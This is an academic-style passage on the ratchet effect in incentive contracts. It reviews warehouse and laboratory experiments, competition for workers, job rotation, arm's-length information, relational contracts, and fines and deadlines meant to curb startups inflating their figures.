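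Fear of dismissal and plans to leave do not seem to explain why workers kept up their speed. The firm's policy was not to dismiss people for being slow, and the result was much the same among those who stayed long enough to benefit fully from lower targets. The comparison group was probably not holding back either. The firm had promised not to use that group's speed to set targets, and it kept its word. Workers had some reason to believe the promise because the firm had run a similar system at another warehouse for several years.

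Abeler and colleagues conclude that most workers did not see how their current speed affected their later bonuses. In their calculations, the firm's profits and the total surplus are always higher than they would be if workers understood the scheme. Workers themselves could gain or lose from not understanding it. They could gain because a firm that expected them to hold back might set targets so high that nobody earned a bonus.

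CCU's sellers seem to have understood their position far better than the warehouse recruits did. The sellers had years to learn how goals worked, whereas the recruits had been in the warehouse for a few weeks. A monthly goal for each product is probably also easier to follow than the warehouse's 75 target rates for different areas. But experience alone did not make workers respond in the ten-month experiment, so the simplicity of the scheme may matter more.

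### What laboratory subjects understand

Laboratory experiments can separate misunderstanding from other reasons agents don't hold back, because the experimenter either decides how the principal will respond or assigns each agent's productivity and so knows who is concealing it. Early results were mixed. Ananish Chaudhuri (1998) used a two-party game in which only the agent knew its costs, and found little evidence that agents responded to the ratchet. David Cooper, John Kagel and co-authors (1999) found a clear response among Chinese students and Chinese managers.

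Abeler and colleagues suggest that the form of the penalty explains the difference. In Chaudhuri's experiment, current effort changed the reward for each later unit of effort, which is difficult to think through. In the experiment by Cooper and co-authors, an agent who revealed high productivity simply lost a sum from later earnings. The managers responded less than the students, though one might expect them to know such situations from work. Cooper and co-authors thought the managers' lower education might be the reason.

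To test the idea, Abeler and colleagues recruited 430 workers from the same warehouse for an online task. They had 90 seconds to click a button as often as possible, and their bonus depended on their clicks divided by a target of 300. Workers knew the rules in advance. The employer never saw their answers, so they had no reason to worry about dismissal or reputation. They played two pairs of periods, and in two of the pay schemes their clicks in the first period of each pair affected their pay in the second.

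In the complex scheme, which copied the warehouse's, the second target was the average of the worker's earlier clicks and a random number close to 300. Leaving aside the minimum and the cap on the bonus, a worker who clicks 450 times in each period earns credit for 1.5 units in the first and, against a target of about 375, 1.2 units in the second. A worker who does nothing in the first period and clicks 450 times in the second faces a target of about 150 and earns credit for 3 units, so this worker is paid more than the other for half as many clicks.

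Under the simple scheme, the target stayed at 300, but the researchers subtracted first-period earnings from second-period earnings, so work in the first period earned nothing overall. The table shows behaviour in the periods when there was an incentive to hold back.

| Scheme | Average clicks | Clicks of a rational worker, according to the estimated model | Workers who mentioned a reason to hold back |
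|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 440 | 397 or fewer | 19% |
| Simple | 337 | 347 | 44% |

Under the complex scheme, workers clicked about as often as others whose targets never changed. Under the simple scheme, their clicking came close to the rational level. That level is far above zero because people like to do well even when it doesn't pay. Another group, which earned no bonus, still clicked about 350 times on average.

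The response also depended on how carefully workers reasoned. Abeler and colleagues gave them three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Those who got at most one right did not respond to the complex scheme, while those who got two or three right held back somewhat. In representative samples, 64 per cent of people get at most one right. Workers who showed more awareness of the ratchet online had also slowed down more in the ten-month warehouse experiment, which suggests that the online task reflects how they behave at work.

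In experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, workers were more likely to overlook the ratchet when the target contained random noise, when present effort changed the later reward per unit and not just the later total, and when the instructions described the consequences in terms of targets instead of money. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025) stress in the published version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality*, that even a little opacity can change behaviour a great deal.

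These results differ from the equilibrium models, in which every strong agent works out how the principal will respond. In the experiments, many agents reveal what they can do because they have not realized that the principal will use this information. A principal can learn much more from such agents than the theory predicts, at least until someone explains the scheme to them.

In an experiment by Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew (2018), subjects did a real task for piece-rate pay, and the rate fell if output passed a clear threshold. Subjects held back when the experimenters measured each person's output separately. They did not hold back when only the group's total output counted, because anyone who slowed down would alone lose pay, while the whole group would benefit from keeping the rate up. Once group members could talk to each other, they held back again. Subjects who held back also got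 less practice and became less productive later, so a ratchet can do harm even after it ends.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, reports an experiment with agents whose productivity was hidden. Agents held back substantially when they could deal with only one firm, but almost stopped doing so when competition was introduced, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

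Field evidence also suggests, though less firmly, that competition weakens the ratchet effect. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck (1999) looked for ratcheting in agricultural contracts and did not find it, which Bojilov and colleagues think may be due to strong competition. At CCU, where the estimated losses are large, sellers have few rival employers they could take their experience to.

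## Substitutes for commitment

If many other employers would pay for a CCU seller's experience, the company could not tighten his terms without losing him.

### Rival employers

*The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and Macleod, 1992) shows that competition for experienced workers makes efficient piece rates possible. Numbers from an experiment by Charness and colleagues can illustrate the argument. A worker keeps the full value of what he produces but pays the firm a fee, as if he were renting a food stand. An able worker does best to produce 100, at an effort cost of 50, and a less able one to produce 50, at an effort cost of 25. A firm that cannot tell them apart charges 15, which both will pay. Only able workers would pay a fee of 33, and they are one in three, so that fee would bring in an average of 11 per worker.

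An able worker earns 35 in the first stage if he produces 100, and 22.5 if he hides his ability and produces 50. The second stage is twice as long, and a firm that knows he is able will charge him 33 instead of 15, which costs him 36 over that stage. He therefore hides his ability, giving up 12.5 in the first stage to save 36 in the second.

Suppose a rival firm is hiring in the second stage and knows nothing about anyone's record. It charges 15, for the same reason the first firm did at the start. The able worker can move there and keep the value of his high output, so his old firm cannot charge him more than 15 either, and he gains nothing by hiding his ability. The rival doesn't need to know who is able, because it collects the same fee from every worker it hires.

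In this argument, rivals can protect a worker without seeing his record, as long as they compete hard for him. *Dynamic Screening with Differentially Informed Principals* (Ahmed 2023) studies two firms that each form their own impression of a worker, for instance in an interview, while only his current employer sees what he produces. The employer's better information weakens the competition for him, so he does not fully reveal his ability. Ahmed finds that a firm can gain by committing to publish what it learns. Publication makes the other firm bid more for able workers, which gives them more reason to stand out. The firm gives up an advantage over its rival, but it saves more on incentives than it loses. Ahmed suggests that this is one reason consulting firms write references for departing staff and help them find new jobs.

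Outside offers do not help if the hidden fact concerns the job. A worker who shows that his machine is easy to run cannot take the machine with him, so his outside offers stay the same. Robert Gibbons showed in 1987 that all piece-rate contracts are inefficient when only the worker knows how difficult the job is. Kanemoto and MacLeod think the two results together may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less common in manufacturing.

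Competition for workers can make an employer's promises credible, but competition for customers is no substitute for it. In Bisceglia and Piccolo (2021), *On the Ratchet Effect in Competitive Markets*, firms compete for customers, yet the ratchet effect remains because each manager can work for only one firm. Managers employed by the state can also lack alternatives. In *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, Roland and Sekkat argue that the state cannot keep its promises because there are no other employers, and that a large enough private sector would make those promises credible.

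Competition among workers can also reduce hiding, even though it doesn't improve the offers they get. When there are more workers than firms, a worker may not be with the same firm in the second stage. Charness and colleagues point out that workers have little reason to accept a loss to mislead a firm they will probably not deal with again.

### Moving people between jobs

An employer can create this kind of turnover on purpose by transferring people between jobs. Soviet enterprises and the American military did this routinely, although each move wasted skills specific to the old job. In *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, Ickes and Samuelson (1987) explain the practice by arguing that someone who will soon leave a job has no reason to hide how productive it is.

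Job changes can raise welfare in the earlier example of the planner and the strong and weak firms if productivity belongs to the job and not to the worker. With a discount factor of 0.9, linear pay and no commitment, the planner can achieve total welfare of at most 2.37 when the same worker stays for both years. If everyone instead changes jobs after the first year, workers in productive jobs produce as much as suits them under the usual one-year bonus of 6/7, and first-year welfare is 1.286. The planner learns which jobs are productive and can offer each newcomer a bonus of 1 and no rent, so second-year welfare is 1.5. The discounted total is 2.64.

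Rotation is therefore worthwhile in this example unless moving workers reduces second-year welfare by more than about a fifth. It even does better than a binding promise to repeat the one-year scheme, which yields 2.44, because no worker stays in a job long enough to earn a second year's rent from knowing it. The example assumes that workers don't hold back to help the colleague who takes over.

Charness and colleagues note that the theory of job transfers still relies on the employer committing to them in advance. At the end of the first year, the employer knows how productive the job is and would rather keep the experienced worker, on terms that leave him no surplus. If he expects that, he will hide the job's productivity. Workers can at least check easily whether the employer follows a rule that everyone moves every two years, whereas they can hardly tell whether it has used what it knows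 to set their next targets.

Rotation and outside competition work in opposite cases. If the hidden fact is the worker's ability, a new post within the organisation protects him only if his record does not move with him.

### Choosing not to look

A principal that never receives the information cannot use it. In the planner's example, suppose a separate payroll office pays the first-year bonuses and never tells the planner who earned them. The planner's best offer for the second year is then the one-year scheme again, so strong firms have no reason to hide their strength. Welfare is 2.44, the same as if the planner had promised to repeat the scheme.

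*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that cheaper information can hurt a principal because it makes some commitments less credible. Crémer's concern is a principal that becomes too lenient. In a constructed example, half of all workers are capable, and each worker knows whether he is. A capable worker succeeds 80 per cent of the time if he works hard and 30 per cent if he does not. The others succeed 20 per cent of the time whether or not they work hard. Working hard costs a worker 3, keeping the job for a second and final year is worth 10 to him, and each success is worth 100 to the employer.

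If the employer sees only results, it replaces anyone who fails, because only one in five of them is capable. Hard work raises a capable worker's chance of keeping his job by 50 percentage points, which is worth 5 to him, so he works hard. If the employer can find out for free who is capable, it keeps all the capable workers, including those who failed. Capable workers then have no reason to work hard, and the overall chance of success in the first year falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

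The employer loses 25 in the first year for information that adds only 1 to its expected output in the second. If finding out cost more than 1, the employer would not do it, and capable workers would know that. A small obstacle to learning can therefore support a large incentive. Crémer's later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), shows that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it knows, which brings the argument closer to the ratchet effect.

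Once the agent has acted, the principal has an incentive to look at the information it was supposed to ignore. In the planner's example, opening the payroll office's files at the end of the first year would raise second-year welfare by 0.21. The separation between the principal and the information therefore has to be hard to undo, for instance because another organisation holds the records. Separation also doesn't help against performance boosting, since an investor that ignores a startup's figures is left with its initial belief.

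Sometimes the principal can observe behaviour but cannot easily interpret it. *Dynamic Screening of Buyers With Heterogeneous Purchase Frequency* (2026) studies a buyer who privately knows how often he needs to buy, rather than how much he values the product. A seller with commitment can take the buyer's whole surplus, for example through limited-time offers. Without commitment, the ratchet effect is milder than usual because a buyer who does not buy may not need anything that day. The seller therefore cannot treat every refusal as a bargaining move, and the buyer may learn less about how to bargain by waiting than by refusing an offer he needed.

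### Promises that a firm keeps for its own sake

The arrangements so far limit what the principal can do or know. Under repeated dealing, by contrast, the principal remains free to tighten the terms but would lose too much by doing so. Relational contracts depend on this, and Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, describe them as common both within and between firms. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) observe that many employees expect and receive a performance bonus that the firm has no legal duty to pay.

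Carmichael and MacLeod (2000) apply the idea to piece rates in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*. Workers paid by the piece should welcome techniques that raise output, but firms tend to cut the rate when workers earn too much, so workers keep good ideas to themselves. In the model, as Bisceglia and Piccolo describe it, the firm lasts forever and each worker stays only briefly. A worker whose rate is cut can do little about it, but later workers can refuse to cooperate.

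Suppose a new worker arrives each year with an improvement worth 10. At the existing piece rate, the worker gets 4 of this and the firm gets 6. If the firm cuts the rate after seeing the improvement, it keeps all 10, but no later worker will show it anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the rate earns the firm 6 a year forever, which is worth 60 today, so it does not cut. If competition had reduced the firm's share of each improvement to 0.5, keeping the rate would be worth only 5, and the firm would cut it. The firm keeps the rate only if it expects to get at least 1 from each improvement.

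Carmichael and MacLeod find that rate cuts are inevitable in a competitive environment, while some firms that face less competition can win their workers' cooperation. They support this with case histories of English cotton spinning in the nineteenth century and of the Lincoln Electric Company in the United States. Their result seems to contradict Kanemoto and MacLeod's finding that competition remedies the ratchet effect. The results probably differ because workers hide their ability in Kanemoto and MacLeod's analysis and a technique in Carmichael and MacLeod's. Rivals will pay for ability because it leaves with the worker, but a firm can go on using a technique after the worker who showed it has gone.

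A principal may have to restrict competition among its agents for a similar reason. Calzolari and Spagnolo, in *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, study a principal that trades repeatedly with one of several agents, when agents have private information and no contract can specify everything that matters. The more the unspecified part matters, the fewer agents the principal allows to compete. It may limit competition to a loyal group, or give a single agent an indefinitely renewable contract. Loyal agents have future business to lose, but the principal gives up some of the benefit of choosing among many.

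Even in a valuable relationship, an agent may not reveal everything it knows. Malcomson's result on groups of types, described earlier, applies to relational contracts. A single agent also has little to threaten the principal with once the principal knows its type, because it can then withhold only its work.

### One employer and many workers

*Turning the Ratchet* (May 2024, revised March 2025) shows how other agents can deter a principal from breaking its promises. In its model, an employer deals with a very large number of workers, some efficient and some not. In each period, the employer offers one contract to workers who have not revealed themselves as efficient and another to efficient workers who do, along with promises about their later pay. Only the current period's contract is binding. But if the employer breaks a promise to anyone, all the workers see it, and those who have not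 yet revealed themselves never will.

This example uses the paper's functional form with rescaled numbers. A worker who does Q units of work produces a value of 12√Q. Each unit costs an efficient worker 2 and an inefficient one 3. Surplus is highest when an efficient worker does 9 units, which creates a surplus of 18, and an inefficient one does 4, which creates 12. An employer that learns nothing pays everyone 12 for 4 units, so an efficient worker keeps 4 in every period. He will reveal that he is efficient only if he gets at least as much by doing so.

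The employer cannot pay the efficient worker his whole reward at once. If it paid more than 3 a unit, inefficient workers would claim to be efficient, take the money and quit. Instead, it can ask the efficient worker for 12 units a period at 3 each, which leaves him 12 after costs but would leave an inefficient worker nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 40 such periods are worth as much to him as 4 a period for ever. After this reward phase, the employer pays him 18 for 9 units, which just covers his costs. Twelve units is more than the efficient amount, but at 9 units the reward phase would last about 58 periods, and the employer would have to resist for longer the temptation to cut his pay.

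During the reward phase, the employer earns 5.6 a period from each worker. It could earn 18 by breaking its promise, a gain of 12.4. If one worker comes forward in each period, about 40 are in the reward phase at any time, so keeping its promises to all of them for one more period costs the employer about 500. In return, another worker comes forward, and knowing his type is worth 6 a period from the next period onwards, which has a present value of 594. The employer therefore always prefers to wait one more period before breaking its promises, so it never breaks them.

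A steady flow like this would eventually use up any fixed workforce, so the proof lets the number of workers who come forward shrink very slowly, which hardly affects the comparison. There must never be a last group, because the employer would have nothing more to learn after it and would stop paying the rewards it still owed. Efficient workers in that group would expect this and stay silent.

For very patient parties, the comparison gives a simple test of whether the employer can get workers to reveal themselves. In the example, this is possible if

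6 > ln(Q/(Q − 4)) · [18 − (12√Q − 3Q)]

for some workload Q of at least 9 units that a worker can manage. The left side is what the employer gains per period from knowing a worker's type. On the right, the logarithm measures the length of the reward phase, adjusted for discounting, and the bracket is the profit that the employer forgoes in each period of it. At 12 units, the right side is 0.405 × 12.4, or about 5.0, so the test is met.

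The table repeats the test for other levels of efficiency, each time with the workload that makes revelation cheapest.

| Efficient worker's cost per unit (inefficient: 3) | Gain from knowing the type | Lowest cost of revelation | Outcome when the parties are very patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.0 | 6.8 | All efficient workers come forward in time |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | All efficient workers come forward in time |
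| 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | Nobody comes forward |

*Turning the Ratchet* proves in general that a principal can more easily get workers to reveal how efficient they are when they differ more in efficiency. If they are nearly alike, the principal gains too little from knowing who is efficient to cover the rewards for revealing it.

In the best arrangement, an efficient worker's pay and workload jump when he reveals that he is efficient, and then decline. The paper cites IT consultants, whose rates often fall once a project needs only maintenance, and the cast of *The Simpsons*, who accepted a pay cut in 2011. These cases fit the prediction, but pay would also fall if the project or show had become less profitable. The paper cautions that workers also become more productive with experience, so their pay may level off after a big promotion instead of falling.

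The result holds only if workers hear about broken promises and respond by keeping their own secrets. Efficient workers must also not be too common (less than two thirds of the workforce in the main example), since otherwise the employer may prefer to drop the inefficient ones. The paper considers only arrangements in which efficient workers announce themselves one group after another, and it leaves open whether other arrangements would do better.

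The most restrictive condition is that new information must never run out. With a fixed and finite group of patient workers, the argument about the last group applies, and nobody reveals what they know. Staff turnover solves this, because new workers bring new secrets. If turnover is high enough, workers may reveal what they know even when the test above fails, since the employer gains little by exploiting a worker who will soon leave. CCU, with its hundreds of sellers, or a large retailer with thousands of suppliers may come close enough to these conditions, but a regulator with a dozen electricity networks probably does not.

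The paper recommends that organisations with commitment problems encourage employees to talk to each other. But workers who can warn each other about a broken promise can also agree to hold back, a risk the model leaves out. Bellemare and Shearer's tree planters seem to have done this after an evening together.

### Deadlines, grace periods and fines

Most of these arrangements do little to stop a bad startup from boosting its figures, because they protect an agent only from the consequences of good results. To reduce boosting, the investor has to make it harder or make exposure less damaging to the startup.

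A fine does the first, and its effect follows from a theorem that Ekmekci and colleagues have already proved. With very precise figures, the investor learns the truth only if its chances to stop come less often than r·c/u. In the example this limit is 0.5 a year, since the discount rate r is 0.5, and the cost of boosting, c, and the startup's earnings while it boosts, u, are both 1 million a year. An expected fine of 0.6 million for each year of full boosting raises c to 1.6 million and lowers u to 0.4 million. The limit then rises to

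0.5 × 1.6/0.4 = 2 chances a year,

which is how often the investor in the example can stop. With a slightly higher fine, very precise figures would expose bad startups almost at once, and the investor would not have to slow its decisions down. This calculation treats the fine as a cost that rises in proportion to boosting and that the investor never sees. In practice, an auditor or a court has to detect the boosting first, and a startup that pays a fine has told its investor a good deal about itself.

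A grace period makes exposure less harmful to a bad startup, which can count on its funding for a while even if it does not boost. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest a grace period but do not work out its effects, so the only support for it is indirect, from the earlier finding that delay can discourage boosting. The investor can still watch the figures during the grace period, and the startup knows when it ends. A bad startup may therefore save its boosting for the final months, much as utilities shift costs into the year that sets their next prices.

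The case for a deadline is also unproved. If the investor commits to ending all funding after two years, a bad startup that boosts throughout can earn at most 1.26 million in present value, compared with 2 million if the funding never ended. It has less to lose, so it should boost less. But the investor must also stop funding every good startup after two years. If the investor makes exceptions for startups with good figures, bad startups again have a reason to boost.
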